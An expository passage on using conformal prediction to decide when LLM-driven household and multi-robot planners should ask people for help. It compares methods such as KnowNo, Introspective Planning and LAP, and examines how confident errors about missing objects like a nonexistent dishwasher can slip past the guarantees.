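This argument also holds for a poor model. Such a model gives the right steps low confidence, which lowers the cut-off and makes the robot ask more often. Ren and colleagues saw this with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E. It still met the 85% target on kitchen tasks, but needed help with 86% of them, compared with 67% for PaLM-2L, their main model.

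### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is that the robot will complete at least a share 1 − ε of its tasks, under these conditions:

- New scenarios come from the same distribution as the calibration cases.
- The robot asks whenever its prediction set does not contain exactly one option.
- The person always answers correctly.
- The written list of objects is right, and the robot can physically carry out the step it chooses.

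The promised success rate is an average over scenarios. A robot that gets 80 easy requests right and half of 20 hard ones right has a success rate of 90%, but someone whose requests are mostly hard would see a lower rate.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so the cut-off from any one small set can fall short of it. With 19 cases, there is about an 8% chance that the cut-off keeps the right step less than 80% of the time. Ren and colleagues reduce this risk by using 400 cases and a stricter setting, so that the target holds for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn. For a target of 85%, they calibrate for roughly 89%.

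Tasks the robot completes with a person's help count as successes. A robot could therefore meet any success target by asking about everything, so the guarantee is useful only if the robot asks fairly seldom. Conformal prediction keeps the average set of options as small as possible if the model's confidences match the true probabilities. But this does not guarantee few questions, because the robot asks one question whether the set contains two options or five.

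### Plans with several steps

If a robot chose correctly 90% of the time at each of five independent steps, it would get the whole task right about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). In practice, the steps aren't independent, because each action changes what the robot faces next.

KnowNo treats a whole task as one calibration case and scores it as one minus the lowest confidence the model gave to any correct step. If the correct steps had confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.35, the score is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. The robot then applies the resulting cut-off at every step. If the correct step with the lowest confidence passes, so do all the others, which extends the guarantee to the whole task. The robot also asks more questions, since a longer task is more likely to include a step where the model's confidence is low.

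Some requests, such as "bring me a soda" when there is both Coke and Sprite, have more than one right answer. For these, the method guarantees only that the set includes the acceptable option with the highest confidence. In a task with several steps, the proof also requires the person to pick that option when asked, even if they would be happy with either soda.

### How often the robot asked

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on two main physical tasks. In one, an arm sorted toy food onto two plates according to a simulated person's tastes. The planner knew only some of those tastes. In the other, a mobile robot in an office kitchen fetched, stored or threw away items from a counter.

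The main comparison is with Simple Set, which adds options in order of confidence, highest first, until their total confidence passes a target. In the knives example, the drawer and the block total only 86%, so with a target of 90%, Simple Set would add a third option. The researchers adjusted Simple Set's target so that both methods planned equally well. All figures in the table are percentages except the number of options.

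| Task | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Options kept | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76 | 74 | 1.72 | 58 (of steps) |
| Sorting food | Simple Set | 76 | 72 | 2.04 | 72 (of steps) |
| Sorting food | Never asks | 41 | 38 | – | 0 |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87 | 76 | 2.22 | 67 |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 87 | 75 | 2.38 | 81 |
| Kitchen | Never asks | 62 | 51 | – | 0 |

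The paper's summary says that KnowNo reduces human help by 10% to 24%, which the published rates show to be percentage points. The reduction was 14 points in the kitchen and 14 points per step in sorting. The 24-point reduction was in simulation at certain success levels. The reduction in the share of whole sorting trials that needed help was only 8 points, because KnowNo asked at least one question in 92% of them and Simple Set did in all of them.

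In the kitchen, KnowNo met its 85% target for correct plans but completed only 76% of tasks. The robot's physical actions worked about 86% of the time, and the guarantee does not cover failed actions.

The simulated tests had 200 trials for each kind of vague instruction, again with a target of 85%. KnowNo asked for help in 18% of trials with unusual names for objects ("receptacle" for a bowl), 69% with vague positions ("next to") and 79% with vague numbers. Overall, it stayed closer to the target than the other methods, which included prompting the model to list the possible options and prompting it to label its own answer "certain" or "uncertain".

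### Vague requests and missing objects

The kitchen tests added other kinds of ambiguity. "Put the Coke in the drawer" didn't specify which of two drawers, "it is rotten" could refer to an apple or a bottle of water, and a request to heat a bowl was dangerous if the robot chose the metal one. In another test with two arms, the robot might not know which side of the table the person was on.

The listed types did not include requests for absent objects. The simulated table always held three blocks and three bowls, and the robot could always achieve the person's goal with them. The results therefore don't directly show how a robot would handle a request involving a missing object, such as a dishwasher.

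The candidate steps can still include absent objects. In one of the worked examples the researchers wrote for the model, the counter has jalapeno chips and rice chips, but one of the four options is to pick up kettle chips. If someone asks for a dishwasher that isn't there, "an option not listed here" would be a correct answer, and the person could then suggest the drawer. The guarantee would cover such requests only if the calibration cases included them about as often as they occur in the home.

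### Cutting out needless questions

A low help rate isn't necessarily good, because a robot should ask when a request is ambiguous. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) separates useful questions from needless ones. Its over-ask rate is the share of clear requests about which the robot asks anyway. Its overstep rate is the share of wrong actions among those the robot takes without asking. The paper also measures how often the prediction set matches the full list of valid options, since a question can include invalid ones, as when a robot asked for soda offers a choice of Coke, Sprite or an apple.

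Liang and colleagues give the planner examples of good reasoning about uncertainty. People label the valid options in 400 tasks, and a language model writes an explanation of each answer. When a new request arrives, the software adds the three most similar tasks to the prompt, and the planner reasons about the options before it chooses. The planner can then either list the valid options, which is called direct prediction, or supply confidences for conformal prediction.

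The table shows results, in percentages, for GPT-4 Turbo on 200 household requests, many of which involve safety. The conformal methods had a target of 85%. Prompt Set asks the model to list the valid options without the added reasoning.

| Method | Included what the person wanted | Asked | Over-ask | Overstep | Set exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5 | 77.5 | 51.3 | 35.3 | 37.5 |
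| Prompt Set | 82.5 | 63.0 | 3.8 | 36.2 | 73.5 |
| Introspective, conformal | 87.5 | 63.0 | 6.4 | 21.6 | 58.0 |
| Introspective, direct | 96.5 | 67.5 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 93.0 |

KnowNo asked for help on about half of the clear requests. Introspective planning cut that to 6.4% with the same kind of guarantee. Prompt Set asked for help exactly as often as the conformal version of introspective planning, but it was wrong far more often when it acted alone, which the help rate doesn't measure.

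KnowNo's overstep rate shows that the 85% target guarantees little about any single action the robot takes without asking. The robot acted without asking in 22.5% of cases, and about a third of those actions were wrong. Those errors made up only 8% of all cases, well within the 15% the target allows.

Direct prediction beat both conformal methods on every measure of accuracy in the table. It has no guarantee, and a designer can't set a target of 95% instead of 85%. But if a planner can list valid options this accurately, it is hard to recommend a guarantee that brings more needless questions and more wrong actions. These results come from one set of requests and a model that is now several generations old.

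Training the planner can also reduce how often it asks for help. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model so that conformal prediction leaves fewer options, and reports smaller sets of options and fewer requests for help than its baselines.

### Looking around instead of asking

A robot that is unsure whether the stove is on can go and look instead of asking a person. In *Explore until Confident*, Ren, Clark and colleagues (2024) use conformal prediction to decide when the robot should stop looking. The robot explores a home to answer a multiple-choice question. After each view, it forms a prediction set and keeps only the answers that have been in every set so far. It stops exploring when only one answer is left.

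Many views have no bearing on the question, and the VLM in these tests often gave confident answers while facing an empty wall. The method therefore also asks the VLM whether the view is relevant and scores each answer as

score = r × (f − 1)

where r is the relevance and f is the confidence in that answer. At a wall with r = 0, every answer scores 0, the highest possible value, so the robot rules nothing out. In front of the stove, with r = 0.9, an answer with a confidence of 0.05 scores −0.86 and will probably drop out.

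The researchers used 300 simulated questions for calibration and 200 for testing. The robot needed about 71% of its permitted steps to answer 58% of the questions correctly, while a method that stopped at a fixed level of relevance needed 85%. On a physical robot, both methods answered four of six questions correctly. In the other two, the VLM misread a view that contained the answer.

Even with all its steps, the robot was right only about 60% of the time. If several answers remain when time runs out, it gives its best guess, which the guarantee doesn't cover. A household robot could instead ask a person which of the remaining answers is right.

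This test addressed the problem of absent objects more directly than KnowNo's did. About a fifth of the questions ask whether something is present, such as a jacket on a bench, so "no" can be the right answer. But GPT-4V drafted the questions from pictures, and some drafts mentioned eyeglasses, a watering can or a remote control that people could not see in the pictures. The researchers removed those drafts, which was sensible for a question set but also meant losing some natural examples of a false premise.

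### Teams of robots

Planning jointly for several robots quickly becomes impractical. Three robots with 20 possible actions each have 20³ = 8,000 joint actions. In *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024), the robots choose in turn, each knowing what the earlier ones chose, so the software scores only 60 options. Calibration covers the whole sequence of choices, as in KnowNo's multi-step version. The paper reports that the robots ask for help less often than with joint planning, and that the difference grows with team size.

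If a robot is left with more than one action, the team chooses again in a different order, and it asks a person only after a set number of attempts. The new order can shrink a prediction set even though the robots have learned nothing new about the room. Wang and colleagues argue that the guarantee still holds because the calibration cases also vary the order. But retrying until one action remains favours orders in which the model is confident, whether or not it is right, so this step should be tested separately. The method also assumes that the robots already know every object and its location.

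### A question or a lesson

KnowNo assumes that once the robot knows what to do, it can do it. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop that assumption. Their robot arm samples ten possible movements, a learned model predicts the result of each, and a VLM describes the results in words. A second VLM chooses the description that fits the instruction, or "none of the above". Conformal prediction then leaves one of three situations:

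- If a single movement remains, the robot carries it out.
- If several options remain, it asks the person what they meant.
- If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take over and show it the movement, and later learns from the correction.

The VLM tended to be overconfident when the instruction was vague, so the researchers have it list what the person might have meant before it judges the movements. If somebody says "my dominant-hand side" and all ten movements go to the right, the VLM has to consider that the person may be left-handed.

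In one physical task, the arm put a cup into a bin labelled "clean" or "dirty". An earlier system without calibration raised success by 45 percentage points for clear instructions but only 15 for vague ones. Adding calibration and questions raised success on vague instructions by another 15 points, or three of 20 trials. The tests used the answer "none of the above" for movements the arm couldn't make, though a missing bin should lead to that answer too.

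Calibrating a model that outputs movements directly is harder, because one uncertain movement may not matter while a series of small errors can ruin the task. *INSIGHT* (2025) trained a separate network to track the model's uncertainty over time and decide when to ask for help. It found conformal prediction useful mainly as a baseline for diagnosis. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) keeps a calibrated threshold but sets it according to whether complete attempts succeed or fail.

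### What the questions cost people

In KnowNo's kitchen test, asking for help raised the share of correct plans from 62% to 87%, but the robot asked 67 questions per 100 tasks, or nearly three for each additional correct plan. A household that made 20 equally ambiguous requests a day would have to answer about 13 questions. Real requests are probably clearer, since the researchers chose many of theirs for their ambiguity, but nobody seems to have measured how many questions people will tolerate before they do the job themselves.

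Yuan and colleagues estimate human effort as the share of a robot's movement steps in which a person intervenes. In the cup task, it was 0.06 for their system, 0.10 when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 0.16 when the robot called for help whenever its action models disagreed. They count a question as one step, on the reasonable ground that talking is easier than steering an arm. But reading and answering a question probably takes much longer than one movement step, and being interrupted is itself a burden. The measure also leaves out the time the person spent watching in the second arrangement, so it understates the effort that method requires.

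Someone has to label calibration cases before the robot is useful. Labelling 400 cases took Ren and colleagues about 1.5 hours for single-step tasks and 4 hours for longer ones. They suggest that a robot could collect such cases from its user at home, but the user would then have to label them. Yuan and colleagues also recalibrate after the robot learns from corrections, because its movements have changed.

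Wrong answers from people weaken the guarantee. If the robot asks about 67% of its tasks and people answer wrongly 5% of the time, an 85% success rate could fall by about 3 points. In a study that *VLN-NF* cites, people misremembered an item's location one time in seven. At that error rate, the success rate could fall by nearly 10 points. In longer tasks, a wrong answer also affects later steps. Wang and colleagues point out that the calibration cases contain only correct decisions, so they don't represent the situation a robot is in after a mistake.

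These results were calculated rather than measured, and they assume that a person's mistakes are unrelated to the robot's uncertainty. When an object is missing, the two are probably related. Someone who forgets that this kitchen has no dishwasher may tell the robot to use one, and if the robot asks "dishwasher or drawer?", the same person may answer "dishwasher". A better question would include what the robot has seen: "I can't find a dishwasher. Should I put the knives in the drawer?"

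## Why do confident inventions get past requests for help?

A robot using KnowNo acts without asking for help whenever exactly one option reaches the cut-off, even if that option is wrong. Suppose somebody tells it to put the knives in the dishwasher, in a kitchen with no dishwasher. The planner gives a confidence of 0.94 to using the dishwasher, 0.03 to the drawer, 0.02 to "an option not listed here" and 0.01 to the other two options combined. The right choice is "an option not listed here", but only the dishwasher reaches the cut-off of 0.28, so the robot goes ahead without asking.

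### Three routes to a single option

The error can start with a false detection. KnowNo's planner reads a written list of the objects in view, with no record of how sure the detector was. A detector might be only 60% confident that a steel door belongs to a dishwasher, but the list still includes a dishwasher. The planner's 0.94 is then reasonable given the false list. Ren and colleagues hope to include the detector's uncertainty in the calibration in future work.

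The options can also all depend on an object that isn't there. The planner writes four options before it scores them, and all four might use a dishwasher the kitchen doesn't have: the top rack, the bottom rack, the cutlery basket, or a wash straight away. If one gets nearly all the confidence, the robot acts. If two pass the cut-off, the robot asks whether the knives go in the rack or the basket, not whether there is a dishwasher. Mullen and Manocha (2024), in *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment*, show how a request can prompt such an option. A person asks for a coffee cup, the list of objects contains nothing by that name, and the planner still offers "pick up coffee cup".

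Finally, even when the list is correct and the options are sensible, a strong language prior may lead the planner to assign nearly all its confidence to the dishwasher. The replies in RoboAbstention's cases of overconfident grounding don't show which of these explanations applies.

### Why the guarantee still holds

Because KnowNo's guarantee is an average over scenarios, it doesn't limit how the failures are spread. Suppose the promised success rate is 90%, missing objects come up in 5% of requests, and the robot fails every one of them. If x is its failure rate on all other requests, it keeps the promise as long as

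0.05 + 0.95x ≤ 0.10

which gives x ≤ 0.053. The robot can fail every request for a missing object if it fails no more than about 5.3% of the rest.

Calibration alone can produce this result. With 400 cases and a 10% error allowance, the software takes the score in position ⌈401 × 0.9⌉ = 361. Suppose 20 of the cases involve missing objects, and the model gave the right option a confidence of 0.02 or less in each. Those cases have the highest scores, so they fill positions 381 to 400. Position 361 belongs to an ordinary case, and the 39 cases above it fail, 19 of them ordinary and 20 with missing objects. To keep total failures just under 10% despite the missing-object cases, the software lowers the confidence cut-off, which makes the robot ask more about ordinary requests.

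Confident errors were common when Liang and colleagues tested KnowNo, but their results don't show how many involved absent objects.

### When confident errors outnumber the allowance

With enough missing-object cases in the calibration set, the cut-off falls among their scores. The table applies the same rule to 400 cases, assuming the missing-object cases always have the highest scores and no two scores are equal. A case fails if the right option is below the cut-off.

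| Missing-object cases | Type of case in position 361 | Ordinary cases that fail | Missing-object cases that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ordinary | 39 of 400 | – |
| 20 | Ordinary | 19 of 380 | 20 of 20 |
| 39 | Ordinary (the hardest one) | 0 of 361 | 39 of 39 |
| 60 | Missing object | 0 of 340 | 39 of 60 |

In the last row, the cut-off is 0.02 or lower because the model never gave the right option more confidence than that when an object was missing. Almost any second option can pass, so on an easy request where the model gives 0.95 to the right step and 0.03 to another, the robot keeps both and asks for help. If the model had given the right option no confidence when an object was missing, the cut-off would be zero and the robot would ask about everything.

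The change is gradual in practice. With 39 missing-object cases, the hardest ordinary case already sets the cut-off, so the robot is probably asking for help often. But once the share of confidently wrong cases exceeds the error allowance, the planner's confidence on ordinary requests no longer affects the cut-off.

Asking this often does have a benefit. In the dishwasher example, the drawer's score of 0.03 would now pass the cut-off, so the robot would ask before it touched the knives. Even if "not listed" were still below the cut-off, the person could halt the robot. KnowNo counts a halt as a failure, but halting is much safer than carrying out the plan.

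Liang and colleagues similarly warn that conformal prediction with a weak model may keep a very broad range of options, including irrelevant or unsafe ones. GPT-3.5's high help rate in Ren and colleagues' kitchen test suggests the same effect. Neither study varied the share of missing objects, so the switch between the two regimes, which the rule implies, remains untested on a robot.

### A home unlike the calibration set

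Both calculations assume that the calibration cases resemble the requests in the home. If no calibration case involves a missing object but 5% of the home's requests do, and the robot fails all of those, its error rate rises from 10% to 0.95 × 10% + 5% = 14.5%, so its success rate falls below the promised 90%.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a general limit on such losses. The error rate can rise by at most

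[N / (N + 1)] × (2d − d²)

where N is the number of calibration cases and d is the total variation distance between the old and new conditions (0 if they are identical, 1 if they don't overlap). Replacing 5% of the cases makes d at most 0.05. With 400 cases, the error rate could therefore rise by up to 9.7 points, to 19.7%. This is a worst case, and the direct calculation gives a smaller loss because it assumes that the other 95% of requests are unchanged.

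According to the paper, only changes that affect the distribution of errors matter to the guarantee. By that reasoning, removing the dishwasher could affect it, but repainting the kitchen might not.

*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes versions of the method for changed conditions. Robust versions allow for a shift of limited size. Weighted versions give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new conditions, but they can't help if none of those cases has a missing object. Adaptive versions don't depend on assumptions about how conditions change. They adjust the cut-off as errors are found, so the robot would have to make some mistakes first, and somebody would have to report them.

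### How well confidence predicts success

*Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (Yin, Bai and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely a planner's confidence tracks its success, using rank correlation, which is 0 if confidence and success are unrelated and 1 if they rank the tasks identically. The study tested two Llama models as planners on tasks from KnowNo's kitchen and tabletop tests.

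| Source of the confidence | Kitchen | Tabletop |
|---|---|---|
| The model states its confidence | 0.221 | 0.328 |
| KnowNo's top option | 0.336 | 0.302 |
| CURE without familiarity | 0.417 | 0.610 |
| CURE | 0.454 | 0.635 |

KnowNo's confidence carries some information, but many failures must have had confidences as high as those of successful tasks. (If each task simply succeeds or fails, ties keep even a perfect ranking below 1, at about 0.87 when half the tasks succeed.)

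In CURE, the researchers' own method, a small network uses the language model's internal representation of the request, scene and plan to predict whether the request is ambiguous and whether the plan will work. Another network is trained on known tasks to imitate the outputs of a fixed random network. If it imitates them badly on a new task, the task is probably unfamiliar, so CURE raises its uncertainty estimate.

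An unusual kitchen might trigger that warning, but CURE receives the scene only as text, so a false entry for a dishwasher would make the kitchen look more ordinary. CURE also has to be trained for each set of tasks, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that its scores still need calibrating against actual success rates.

Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that models that output movements directly also have miscalibrated confidence. One of their remedies is Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts raw confidence into a better estimate of the chance of success. This can correct a model that is too confident on average. But if the model is equally confident whether or not there is a dishwasher, the curve gives both cases the same corrected value.

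None of these studies tests absent objects separately. Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) come close in *AmbiK*, a dataset of 1,000 pairs of clear and ambiguous kitchen instructions. They tested KnowNo and two other conformal methods with four language models, found the task difficult for all of them, and concluded that the models' probabilities are probably a poor measure of uncertainty. But every kitchen in *AmbiK* has a dishwasher, so a planner that always assumes one is never wrong. The researchers also had a language model draft the clear instructions and kept only those without hallucinations. This suits a test of ambiguity, but it removes the requests that would test how planners handle missing objects.

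Liang and colleagues built three extra test sets for changed conditions: 200 clear instructions, 200 ambiguous ones, and 100 with new scenes. None is specifically about missing objects. It is also unknown how training to shrink prediction sets, as in *CoFineLLM*, affects requests that involve missing objects. Smaller sets mean the robot asks fewer questions, and some of the questions it no longer asks might have exposed a false assumption.

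### Scoring whether a step is possible

Mullen and Manocha's system, LAP, multiplies the planner's confidence in each option by a feasibility score. In its simplest form, the feasibility score is 1 if every object in the option is on the robot's list and 0 otherwise. If the list has no dishwasher, the dishwasher option's overall score falls from 0.94 to 0. No other option reaches the 0.28 threshold, so the robot asks for help.

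With this score, the simulated robot needed help with 8.9% of tasks at a 60% success rate, while KnowNo needed help with 30.1%. In kitchen tasks with a real wheeled robot, LAP also asked GPT-4 whether each step was possible and safe. At a 70% success rate, LAP needed help with 42% of tasks and KnowNo with 63%. The robot had no arm, so a person loaded the objects. Mullen and Manocha compared the methods over a wide range of cut-offs, so these gains aren't guaranteed unless somebody recalibrates with the new scores. They don't report how many confident errors the scores caught.

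The main tests used correct object lists. If the list wrongly includes a dishwasher, the simple score is 1 and the error goes undetected. LAP has another score for this problem, which averages an open-vocabulary detector's confidence that the objects an option mentions are in the image. In 20 additional scenarios, the VLM LLaVA wrote the object list and invented objects in four. Mullen and Manocha say the detector-based score was very useful for screening these out, but they give no detection rate.

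Averaging the detector's confidences can let a high value for an object that is present offset a low value for one that is missing. Suppose the detector gives 0.95 to the knives and 0.05 to the dishwasher. The average is 0.5, so the dishwasher option scores 0.94 × 0.5 = 0.47 and still passes a cut-off of 0.28. Using the lowest confidence instead would reduce the score to 0.94 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05.

A feasibility score can also keep the robot from asking a useful question. If the planner gave 0.60 to the dishwasher and 0.35 to the drawer, the robot would normally ask which to use. But if the feasibility score rules out the dishwasher, only the drawer remains, and the robot puts dirty knives there without mentioning that it found no dishwasher. The robot should tell the person whenever it rules out an object they named.

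Another approach is to write the assumption down. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, lists a recent method that revises plans against explicit assumptions. A robot can check an assumption such as "there is a dishwasher in this kitchen" however confident its planner is.

### Seeing clearly and planning badly

A robot can recognise everything in view and still make a bad plan, so *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Bhatt, Yang and colleagues, 2024) calibrates two scores. The perception score estimates whether the model has identified the objects correctly, and the decision score estimates whether the plan obeys a set of written rules, such as waiting for pedestrians. The robot takes another picture if the perception score is below 0.7, and it doesn't carry out the plan if the decision score is below 0.7.

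Their tests involve driving, but one example closely resembles the missing dishwasher. The instruction mentions a traffic light that isn't there. The model recognises what is in the picture, so its perception score is high, but the mismatch lowers its decision score. In another scene, the model was told to turn right at a stop sign that didn't exist. Before further training, it planned to pay attention to the stop sign and then turn right, although pedestrians were crossing.

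Taking new pictures did little to improve such plans. It raised the average perception score from 0.84 to 0.94, but the average decision score only from 0.28 to 0.31. Training the model on plans that had passed a rule check raised the decision score to 0.96. After that training, four of 50 plans still broke a rule, and all four had decision scores below 0.7, so the robot would have rejected them. With only four bad plans, though, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 40% to 100%. The paper doesn't report how many good plans the same threshold would have blocked.

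A household version would need a rule such as "never load an appliance that the robot hasn't seen". It would still be vulnerable to a confident false detection. If the vision model labels an oven "dishwasher" with a confidence of 0.97, the perception score will probably be high, and the plan will appear to obey the rule.

A robot can pass its detector's uncertainty on to the planner. *The Role of Predictive Uncertainty and Diversity in Embodied AI* (2024) describes doing this by sampling possible versions of the scene and running the planner on each. Suppose the detector gives the dishwasher a probability of 0.7, so seven of ten sampled object lists include it. The planner gives 0.94 to the dishwasher and 0.04 to the drawer when the list includes a dishwasher, and 0.06 and 0.90 when it doesn't.

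- Dishwasher: 0.7 × 0.94 + 0.3 × 0.06 ≈ 0.68
- Drawer: 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.90 ≈ 0.30

Both options pass the cut-off of 0.28, so the robot asks for help. This wouldn't work if the detector's confidence were 99%, or if the planner chose the dishwasher regardless of the list.

### Why twenty samples can share one mistake

Another way to detect uncertainty is to run the planner several times and have the robot ask for help if the answers differ. This catches errors that vary between runs. If the planner picks the dishwasher in half of its answers and the drawer in the other half, the robot has a good reason to ask.

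But if the planner gives the dishwasher a probability of 0.94 each time, about 19 of 20 answers will choose it. Repeating the question only estimates the same 0.94, with 20 times the computation. Even if the random choices are independent, all 20 answers depend on the same object list and language prior, so their agreement shows that the planner is consistent but is not evidence that the dishwasher exists.

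Ren and colleagues tried a stronger version called Ensemble Set, which changed the examples in the prompt for each of 20 runs. It often performed well, but in some scenarios the planner missed the right option in all 20 runs, so the method gave that option a probability of zero. Asking for more help then stopped improving the success rate.

Zollo and Zemel's other remedy, combining results from several prompts, could have the same limitation here, because every rewording of "put the knives in the dishwasher" is likely to mention the dishwasher. Using a different model may help more, but models can share a prior. A new camera angle or a separately trained detector is more useful because it adds evidence about the room.

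### A separate cut-off for missing objects

Calibrating each type of request separately would stop one type from using up another's error allowance. With a shared cut-off, 39 of the table's 60 missing-object cases failed and none of its 340 ordinary ones did. Separate cut-offs would fall at position 55 of 60 and position 307 of 340, so five missing-object cases and 33 ordinary ones would fail, keeping both groups within the 10% limit. The robot would ask about nearly every missing-object request, as it should, without asking about every ordinary one.

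With a 10% allowance, the rule cannot set a cut-off from a group of fewer than nine cases, so the robot would have to keep every option. Nine cases are enough, but the resulting cut-off would vary widely from one set of nine to another.

The robot also has to sort each request before it acts. It can sort by whether its detector found every object that the request or plan mentions, since it can't know whether the dishwasher really exists. That would help when the planner assumes an object the detector didn't find. But if the detector mistakes the oven for a dishwasher, the request goes into the ordinary group, the higher cut-off applies, and the robot acts without asking.
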